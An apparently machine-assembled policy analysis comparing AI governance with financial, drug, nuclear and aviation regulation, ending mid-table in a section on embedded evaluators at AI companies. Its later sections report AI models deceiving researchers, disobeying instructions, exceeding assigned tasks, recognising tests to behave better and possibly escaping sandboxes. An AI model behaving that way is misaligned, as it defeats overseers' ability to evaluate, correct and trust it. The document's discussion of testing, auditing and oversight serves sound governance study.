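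Few governments outside the United States and China have a leading AI developer on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what jurisdictions outside those two countries have done, including the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026, for rules on systemic risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

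The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22 percent, are binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

Testing requirements have even less legal force. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, six are binding. Ninety allow or require self-assessment. Most of the provisions that call for a test do not define a failing result. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

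One possible exception in their data is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, which they count as a binding evaluation duty that reaches developers. But under that article, companies only have to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI certified before they offer it, and whether AI is high-impact depends on uses such as health care or hiring. The general conclusion therefore seems right, though Korea comes closer to being an exception than the other countries in the sample.

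Several governments have set up bodies that can test AI models but cannot act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests, but only on models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order changes. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's has enforcement powers. If the FDA had only the British institute's powers, it could publish its doubts about a drug but could not stop the company from selling it.

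The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well in these counts, and they did not measure how much each provision matters. A rule can also have more practical force than its legal form suggests. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". That pressure works best on companies that need the ministry's goodwill or contracts, and is weaker on foreign developers that need neither.

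### South Korea's law

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Like the EU, Korea makes developers assess their own models and report to the state.

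But the Korean law covers fewer models. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. In the EU, passing the computing threshold is enough unless the provider shows that its model is an exception. The model in the earlier example, which just passes the EU's threshold, would need more than eight times as much training computation to reach Korea's.

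| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, plus two other tests |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | None in the AI law |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

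The Korean law also does not mention any catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control, both of which every signatory to the EU's Code must examine. The fine is trivial for a large developer, and the government promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Korean act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents, although a draft notice for the largest models may close part of the gap. The only channel they found is in voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies, rather than AI developers, to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could become systemic, even if no harm has happened yet.

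### Supervising the suppliers that banks depend on

Financial supervisors can often act on AI without a new law, because banks already answer to them. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, even though the guidance is not formally binding.

The weakness of this approach is that the bank may not know enough about the model. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may keep known flaws confidential, and that some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but give developers duties that match their knowledge and control. This is sensible because a bank cannot inspect how a developer trained its model.

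The EU and the UK already supervise some technology suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European financial authorities designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt financial services. They consider how many important firms rely on a supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. In November 2025, they designated the first 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg.

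The list included no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM develop models, but they qualified as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. A specialist developer could qualify later, even if banks use its model only through a cloud company, because DORA counts indirect reliance.

An AI developer designated under DORA would have to open its records and premises to a European supervisor and pay for the supervision. If it refused to hand over information, it could face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a developer with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day. A developer based outside the EU would need to set up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of designation for banks to keep using it. The supervisor could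 recommend changes to the developer's security, testing or subcontracting but could not impose them. As a last resort, national authorities could make banks stop using the service. This is a serious threat to a supplier with many bank customers, but carrying it out could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

In Britain the Treasury designates "critical third parties", which must then map their important services, test whether they could withstand disruption and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any firms, so the duties did not yet apply to anyone, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers.

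### When many banks use the same model

DORA and the British regime mainly aim to keep services running. A model can stay online and still do damage, for instance by advising a hundred banks to sell the same bonds on the same morning. Four advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board studied such dangers in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, December 2025). They compared eleven existing features of AI with five sources of financial crises, such as common exposures and heavy borrowing. They judged that the difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five sources, and that dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models could each worsen four.

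This is expert judgment about possible channels, and the advisers did not estimate how strong any of them is. But the concern about similar models has a firm basis in arithmetic. Suppose *n* banks' losses each have standard deviation *σ* and every pair has correlation *ρ*. The standard deviation of their average loss is then

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If 100 banks have unrelated losses, their average loss varies only a tenth as much as one bank's loss. If a shared model raises the correlation between their losses to 0.3, the average varies 55 percent as much, and increasing the number of banks to 1,000 barely reduces that. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the tables of debts between banks used in traditional stress tests do not capture this kind of risk well.

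Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result for AI agents that take actions. The two Federal Reserve economists argue that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk, so regulators should act in advance to limit dependence on any single model. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their conclusion about monitoring rests largely on the assumption that a review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. Their case for limiting dependence is stronger, because a shared flaw affects all users even when they are monitored.

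Cecchetti and colleagues are less sure that new tools are needed, and think existing ones will probably suffice with adjustments such as larger capital and liquidity buffers and more automatic trading halts. But they also write that concentration among providers and similarity among models may require fundamental changes beyond current bank regulation. The second view is more convincing, because a larger buffer helps a bank survive a model's error but gives the developer no reason to prevent it.

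The advisers suggest giving AI providers "skin in the game", so that they lose money when their models cause harm. This would first require clear rules on who is legally responsible for an AI system's actions. They note that EU macroprudential authorities have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based elsewhere. They also say that DORA covers only suppliers' cloud services and not the systemic risks that suppliers create. This understates DORA's scope, because the first list of designated suppliers includes consultancies and data companies, and the designation criteria include the effect of a large failure on financial stability. But they are right that DORA's aim is resilience. It requires banks to plan how they would replace a critical supplier, but switching from one AI developer to another gives little protection if both models make the same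 mistakes.

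## Why responsibility is divided differently across sectors

The table compares the usual arrangement in each of the nine cases and leaves out exceptions, such as the living wills that banks write themselves.

| Case | Assesses the risk | Sets the acceptable level | Prevents harm | Checks the evidence | Pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Officials, from banks' data | Officials | Bank | Officials | Owners and bondholders, then other banks or the state |
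| Designated non-banks (US) | Officials | Officials | Company | Officials | Owners and creditors, or the state in a rescue |
| Clearing houses (EU) | Clearing house | Law | Clearing house | Officials | Defaulting member, clearing house, then other members |
| Medicines | Company | Officials | Company | Officials | Company, if victims can prove their case; a fund for vaccines |
| Nuclear power (US) | Operator | Officials | Operator | Officials and other operators | Insurers, then all reactor owners, up to a cap |
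| Aircraft (US) | Manufacturer | Officials | Manufacturer | Officials and the manufacturer's own staff | Manufacturer |
| Online platforms (EU) | Platform | Platform, but officials can object | Platform | Auditor paid by the platform, then officials | Mostly users |
| AI models (EU) | Provider | Provider, but officials can object | Provider | Provider and outside testers, then officials | Left to general liability law |
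| AI models (California) | Developer | Developer | Developer | No official has to | Left to general liability law |

The firm is responsible for preventing harm in every row, because nobody else runs the activity. Officials assess the risk themselves only for banks and other financial companies. The state sets the acceptable level of risk in the six older regimes, while platforms and AI developers set their own, at least at first. Checking varies the most. Drug regulators can repeat a company's analysis, while in California no official has to examine an AI developer's evidence. The aircraft row is the only one where the firm alone pays for harm, without a cap or conditions.

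Three scholarly accounts bear on these differences. One concerns whether to rely on lawsuits or rules, another what kind of rule to write, and the third who should audit the firm.

### Lawsuits or rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four considerations. Liability works better when firms know more about the danger than officials do, because it lets firms choose their own precautions. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for the harm, or when victims would probably not sue, for instance because they cannot trace the harm to its source. The fourth consideration is the cost of running each system.

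Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out the trade-off mathematically. A firm facing liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that victims sue, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The firm knows its own *h*. The regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

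The earlier precaution costs $200 million a year and halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm at one firm and $100 billion at another, the precaution averts $500 million of expected harm a year at the first and only $50 million at the second.

| Rule | Who takes the precaution | Net gain to society per year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, if both firms can pay and victims always sue | The more dangerous firm | $300 million |
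| The same standard for both firms | Both | $150 million |
| Liability, if each firm is worth $50 billion and victims sue half the time | Neither | $0 |

The uniform standard wastes $150 million a year at the safer firm, but it is still much better than liability that deters nobody.

In the model, combining liability with regulation is usually best. Liability pushes the most dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard and waste less on unneeded precautions at the safer firms. If firms have too little to lose, however, none of them goes beyond the standard, and adding liability changes nothing. The model includes only the costs of care and harm, not the value of compensating victims. Compensation is a good reason to keep nuclear liability even where it deters little.

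Shavell thought the law's choices between liability and regulation were broadly rational, and the table mostly supports this. TEPCO could not pay for Fukushima, and Nasdaq Clearing could not have covered its member's default on its own. Merck could pay, but patients struggled to prove that Vioxx had caused their heart attacks, and users of a platform would have similar trouble proving that it had harmed them.

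Aircraft fit Shavell's model less well. In the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing could pay damages, everyone knew it had made the planes, and it understood their design better than the FAA did. The model implies that liability should be the main control under these conditions, yet an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. An extended version of the model could explain this, since it allows regulation to correct firms that underestimate a danger. But that works only if the regulator understands the danger better than the firm does, and the FAA did not in the case of the 737 MAX.

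Nuclear power and vaccines fit Shavell's model poorly for a different reason. The model takes a firm's inability to pay as a given that the law must work around, but in these industries Congress chose to weaken liability. It capped what reactor owners owe and moved most vaccine claims to a public fund because it wanted companies to enter or stay in these industries.

California's AI law, SB 53, fits this explanation worst. A developer could hardly pay for the damage from a catastrophe, which favors binding limits on risk. It also knows more about the risk than officials do, which favors liability. SB 53 sets no limit on the risk and gives victims of an accident no new right to damages.

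### What kind of rule to write

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as a maximum exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Which kind is practical depends on how similar the firms are and how easily officials can measure the results.

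| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Technology-based or performance-based rules | Performance-based rules |
| Results are hard to measure | Technology-based rules | Management-based duties |

Food safety belongs in the bottom right corner. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and perishable meat may have to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. Processors also differ too much for one method to suit them all. Since the 1990s regulators have therefore required each processor to find the points where contamination could occur, set limits for them and record whether it meets those limits.

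A requirement to plan can be enough by itself when the firm benefits from carrying out the plan. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because using fewer chemicals can save money. Where safety only costs the firm money, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Temu, for example, rated toys as high-risk but then failed to prioritise them for checks.

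Enforcement is difficult because a firm can hide what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an expert insider would notice are also the easiest to leave out of a plan. Early on, the FDA visited each American fish processor only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the production line it had chosen to examine was not running. Three years after the duty began, most processors still had plans that broke the rules.

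The typology fits platforms and AI models well, because the services differ, the technology changes quickly and nobody has a good measure of harm to society. It also fits medicines, where trials measure results and the company is free to choose the molecule. Aircraft makers have to meet a numerical target, but they calculate a chance of one in a billion rather than observe it. Coglianese and Lazer would accept this as a measurable result if officials could predict it accurately from the design. Boeing's prediction, which depended on how fast pilots would react, was wrong.

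Banks clearly don't fit Coglianese and Lazer's theory. Under that theory, banks should have management-based duties, because they differ widely and nobody can directly measure how much one of them would add to a crisis. Banks do have one such duty, which is to write living wills, but officials set their capital surcharges with a formula. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm generally knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it does. That is doubtful for a bank, because the harm from its failure depends partly on the condition of other firms.

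### Who checks the evidence

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments audit firms themselves and when they leave it to private auditors. It compares nine regimes, eight American and one the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, it records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. It then rates seven conditions as low (1 point), medium (2) or high (3).

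| Condition | What they used to measure it |
|---|---|
| Severity of harm to outsiders | The British government's register of national risks |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the technical standards and the share still in preparation |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are |
| Sensitivity of the information | Official rules on who may see it |
| Market concentration | An index based on firms' market shares |
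| Rarity of the auditors' skills | Salaries |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |

Stein and colleagues link public auditing mainly to the first five conditions. They argue that a dangerous, poorly understood product needs an independent auditor, that officials can be trusted with secrets, and that a concentrated market gives them fewer firms to audit. Private auditors are more efficient when the danger is low and many audits are needed. The next table gives each regime's published average, its average for the first five conditions alone, and its rank for how much of the auditing public bodies do.

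| Regime | Published average | First five conditions | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Online platforms | 2.00 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 1.6 | 7 |
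| Company accounts | 1.43 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 1.6 | 9 |

Public involvement rises almost in step with the published average, but the first five conditions alone separate only the top of the list from the bottom. Four regimes tie at 2.0 on these five, even though officials take part in all three stages of auditing medical software and only help write the standards for power grids. Medical software and online platforms have higher published averages mainly because they attract more public attention, which is more a political condition than a technical one.

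Stein and colleagues acknowledge that nine regimes are too few to establish cause and effect. They also did not measure whether any regime's audits work, but assumed, following earlier theory, that audits are effective when the auditor suits the conditions. Their ranking therefore describes what governments do, without establishing that it is wise.

The study's measurements are also rough. It rates medical software high for severity because of the risk of an accident with dangerous goods. It classes the market for defence contractors as highly concentrated, although the index value it lists, 176, is well inside its own range for low concentration. Three of the published averages leave out one condition, though correcting them would not change the order.

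Aviation ranks second, which is hard to reconcile with Boeing having a unit of about 1,500 people that approves designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA takes part in every stage of the audit, but the ranking barely reflects how much of each stage it does. AI is even harder to place, because Stein and colleagues could only narrow its average to between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that covers six of the nine regimes.

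### Inside one product or between firms

All three accounts treat the firm as the source of the danger, and they work best when the danger is inside a product. A drug company can test its drug and an aircraft manufacturer can test its plane, so the law requires them to assess the risk and officials to check the result. When the danger arises from how firms interact, no single firm can assess it, so officials assess it for large banks and designated non-banks.

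Spotting a systemic risk requires someone who can see the whole of it, usually but not always a public body. A private clearing house, unlike a single bank, can see every member's position in the contracts it clears. American opioid law relied on wholesalers to spot suspicious orders, even though only the DEA could see all the shipments to a pharmacy.

Who sets the acceptable level of harm seems to depend more on whether anyone can measure the harm before release. A drug trial produces figures that officials can accept or reject. There is no agreed measure of the harm from a stream of sad videos, or from a model that might help someone build a weapon, so a legislator would not know what number to set as a limit. This is the best technical reason for letting platforms and AI developers decide first what level is acceptable.

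But a government can set requirements without a good measure of risk. The Fed could not measure how much harm a bank's failure would do, so it chose a reference bank and imposed surcharges relative to it. The Council was just as uncertain about MetLife, and a court overturned the company's designation. Under drug law, the same uncertainty would keep a product off the market. These outcomes differ because lawmakers and judges assign the burden of proof differently.

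What people can measure also depends on what the law has required them to measure. After the American drug law of 1962 required well-controlled studies, companies had to produce the evidence that officials now use to judge a drug. Firms have little reason to develop good measurements unless they are required to, so a government that waits for such measurements before setting a limit may wait a long time.

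### Scandals, agencies and staff

Technical conditions cannot easily explain why laws change when they do. Untested drugs were dangerous before 1962, and large non-banks could already spread a crisis before 2008. In both cases Congress acted after a disaster drew attention to the danger.

Thalidomide also shows that a scandal can lead to rules that address a different problem. The best-known requirement of the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments, proof that a drug works, would not have prevented the thalidomide scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been investigating the drug industry for years, largely because of its prices, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to pass a law.

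The 2008 financial crisis allows a better test, because many countries faced it at once and tried to agree on common rules, but the results still varied. *Tamers of Finance* (James, 2023) compares macroprudential rules in the United States and Japan for banks and for asset managers, the companies that run investment funds.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Very strict after 2008, slightly looser from 2017 | Very strict after a banking crisis in the late 1990s, moderate after 2008 |
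| Asset managers | Moderate after 2008 and again after 2014 | No macroprudential rules |

James argues that politicians impose their own preferences on financial regulation when it is getting a lot of public attention. When attention fades, the outcome depends mainly on the regulators' priorities, and conflict between regulators tends to make the rules stricter. The reform of American money market funds fits this argument reasonably well, since the Securities and Exchange Commission acted only after pressure from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which includes the banking regulators.

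The comparison is well designed, because looking at two sectors in one country holds national institutions constant, and looking at one sector in two countries holds the technical features of the business constant. But it yields only four cases. By James's account, Japan's asset managers had also long struggled to grow, so officials had a technical reason to worry less about them. James also explains how strict the rules are rather than who carries out each task.

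Staffing affects who does what more directly. Canada and the US face the same danger from fish processing and use the same type of rule, but Canada approves processors' safety plans in advance, while the FDA, which has fewer resources for the job, looks at them only when it inspects. History also affects the division of responsibility. The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in meat plants all the time, under laws that go back to 1907, but it had hired them to look at carcasses. When plants had to write safety plans, the inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan but generally could not judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans.

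Governments also tend to give new tasks to existing agencies. AI developers in California report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and New York is setting up its AI office inside its financial regulator. Neither choice follows from the three accounts.

The effect of lobbying is harder to isolate. California dropped independent audits from its AI bill, and New York dropped a ban on unreasonably risky models. Developers' influence could explain these changes, but so could legislators' doubts that anyone could carry out such audits or apply such a standard. In Europe, the model providers' duties took effect on time even though more than 40 companies had asked for a two-year delay.

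The technical and political explanations are compatible. In 1984 an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, which led American regulators to look for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. The rule they adopted in 1992 covered more than 25,000 very different facilities, which, by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, explains why it took the form of a management-based duty. Similarly, in the nine cases, technical conditions better explain who assesses a risk, while politics better explains when the law changes and how strict it becomes.

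The three regimes that let firms set the acceptable level of risk are the newest, their harms are among the hardest to measure, and none of them has yet had a disaster on the scale of thalidomide or 2008. Nine cases are too few to tell which of these differences explains why the decision is left to firms. After the TikTok investigation, the European Commission proposed a fixed rule for children's feeds in the KIDS Act, although nobody had agreed on how many sad videos are too many. This is limited evidence that a government can take the decision back from firms before it has a good measure of the harm, if the harm has attracted enough attention.

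## What the precedents imply for general-purpose AI

Governments could also set limits for general-purpose AI models before they have a good measure of the harm. Most proposals for doing so borrow a method from an older sector, such as approval from medicines, shared liability from nuclear power or resident examiners from banking. None of these sectors is a good guide to all five tasks.

### Approval before release

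In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. Supporters of this idea often cite drug approval. The main attraction of licensing is that it would put the burden of proof on providers, who would have to wait for officials to accept their evidence before releasing a model, which the EU AI Act does not require.

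*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, explains why the simple form of the drug-approval model fits AI poorly. A drug trial tests one drug for one disease, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and other companies build it into their own products, so it is hard even to define the regulated product. Officials would also have to look for harms nobody has thought of yet.

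Testing has limits even for a single, well-defined failure. If testers try 300,000 typical requests and the model never fails, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 requests. A model that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion requests without a failure. Aircraft makers get around this problem by combining the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody can yet calculate a model's failure rate that way. Attackers also search for unusual requests that make the model fail, which a sample of typical requests may not include. And unlike a drug in a trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists such recognition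 among the limits of outside testing.

Regulators could still require approval for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. An AI regulator could set a limit by comparison, as the Fed did with its reference bank. It could cap how much a new model raises an untrained person's success rate on a dangerous laboratory task above the rate achieved with the tools available in, say, 2025. The date would need to stay fixed, because if each model could add 5 percentage points to the success rate achieved with the previous one, ten releases could add 50.

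Deciding when a developer should need approval is harder. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the model was finished, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A closer precedent in drug law is therefore the start of human trials, which the FDA has 30 days to stop. An AI regulator could have a similar power to stop a developer from first using a new model inside the company.

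Even that would be difficult at the current pace of releases. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models later that month, and planned another for October. A regulator could hardly review each model from scratch, so it would have to rely on earlier approvals for whatever had not changed. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified this way, and played down the change that mattered most. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide for itself which changes were significant.

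### The model that OpenAI held back

Opponents of approval can reply that developers already restrain themselves. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

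No law made OpenAI hold the model back, and people expected it to be a major improvement, so the decision is evidence of restraint. It is weaker evidence of how a firm would act in the cases that matter most, where the harm falls on outsiders, as it would if the model helped one customer in ten million to make a weapon. Restraint is harder in those cases. Here OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The cost to OpenAI was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also decided for itself what standard the model had to meet. Merck, too, withdrew Vioxx voluntarily, but more than four years after a trial had linked the drug to extra heart attacks.

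The episode does weaken one objection to approval, because it shows that developers can measure at least some dangerous behaviour before release. OpenAI's tests were good enough to stop a product it wanted to sell. A regulator could require every developer to run similar tests and set the passing score.

### What a provider can see and control

Nuclear law makes the operator responsible for assessing and preventing accidents, and the AI Act treats model providers similarly. The comparison holds well for a model's development, because the provider chooses the training data, can test partly trained versions and controls the computers they run on.

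Some critics think the model is the wrong target. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), give the example of a persuasive email. Whether the email is marketing or fraud depends on who receives it and where its links lead, and the model that writes it lacks that information. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences at the point of harm, such as email filters.

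Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also find the model too narrow a target, but they focus on the company. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company decision-making, and that a model can do harm without being released. The two criticisms apply to different dangers. A provider can do little about a convincing fraud, but whether a model escapes during a test depends heavily on the provider's sandbox and monitoring. Nuclear regulators already license the operator and inspect its staff and procedures as well as the reactor.

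The nuclear comparison is also misleading in other ways. A reactor stays in one place under one operator, who can shut it down, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. Engineers also understand how a reactor core melts, so they can estimate how likely a meltdown is. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that developers may have unintentionally trained models to do well on the existing tests without making them safer. The operator's prime responsibility for safety is therefore a better precedent than the numerical limit on core damage, at least until somebody can calculate an equivalent figure for AI.

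Providers also cannot see which mistakes their models share with competitors' models. Suppose a bank asks three companies' models to check each payment for fraud, and each model misses 1 percent of frauds. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same fraud once in a million frauds. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a flaw common to all three, that rises to about once in a thousand. The bank would then face about a thousand times the risk it expected, even if each provider had accurately reported its own 1 percent error rate.

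### A public body with a view of all the models

In finance, public bodies look for shared weaknesses like this one. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an equivalent for AI in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They called the approach "technoprudential", after macroprudential regulation, and suggested an international board modelled on the Financial Stability Board.

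Such a body could ask all the leading models the same questions and count the wrong answers they had in common. It could also repeat the Bank of England's exercise with AI companies and their largest customers, asking each what it would do if a widely used model had to be switched off. If most customers planned to move to the same competitor, the exercise would show whether that competitor had enough computing power to serve them.

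The first of these jobs is easier in AI than in finance, because anyone with an account can test a released model, whereas a bank's debts are confidential. The difficulty is knowing what to test for, since an AI body would have few past failures to guide it. Financial supervisors know from past crises to look for property loans and short-term funding.

Sceptics can point to the weakness of similar bodies, such as the European Systemic Risk Board and the American Council. The DEA's handling of opioid shipments is perhaps a better warning, because that agency had the data and the power to act but did too little with them. An AI body would therefore need a duty to follow up what it finds. The simplest option would be to give the task to an agency that can already demand changes, such as the EU's AI Office, although its 36 evaluators could not do it alongside their present work.

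### Private auditors for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check developers' evidence. The auditors would see confidential information, verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They think public disclosure would not be enough, because many details are rightly secret and take an expert to interpret.

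They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second level, which requires more inside information and covers risks across the company. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so a company that met the near-term goal might still be deceiving its auditors.

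The proposal borrows its main safeguard from accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. A similar body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Standard contract terms would stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, and findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. That last rule suits AI because a company may change its model a few weeks after an audit. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofit and private groups that assess AI models, so they have both experience of this work and an interest in who does it.

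Others want to give private bodies a larger role. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests voluntary certification by authorised private bodies. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

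Private bodies have a serious advantage over the AI Office because they can hire faster and pay more. But competition between supervisors can reward the least demanding one. Before 2008, credit rating agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. To address this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government revoke the licence of a regulator that missed its targets, but this works only for harms frequent enough to measure. Ball's exchange would also weaken liability before anyone knew how reliable the certificates were.

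### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Private assessors have already begun to work inside the leading companies. From late August 2026, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions became public every week or two, and Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

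According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

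Anthropic compared this to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before these terms came out. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close friends at AI companies. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Above all, a bank examiner has state power, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

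The terms resolve some of this, because a checker's friendships within the company are less worrying if the company cannot stop it from publishing, but they do not resolve the point about authority. A closer precedent is INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, which got results at Peach Bottom partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already shut the plant down. No American regulator could shut down an AI developer based on METR's findings.

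On November 5, METR published its first major result from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

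A companion report shows why the access was still worth having. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. When developers choose their own limits, someone has to be able to say publicly that a developer may have passed one. But readers have to take METR's word, because they cannot see most of the evidence.

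### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the assessors' statements and from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
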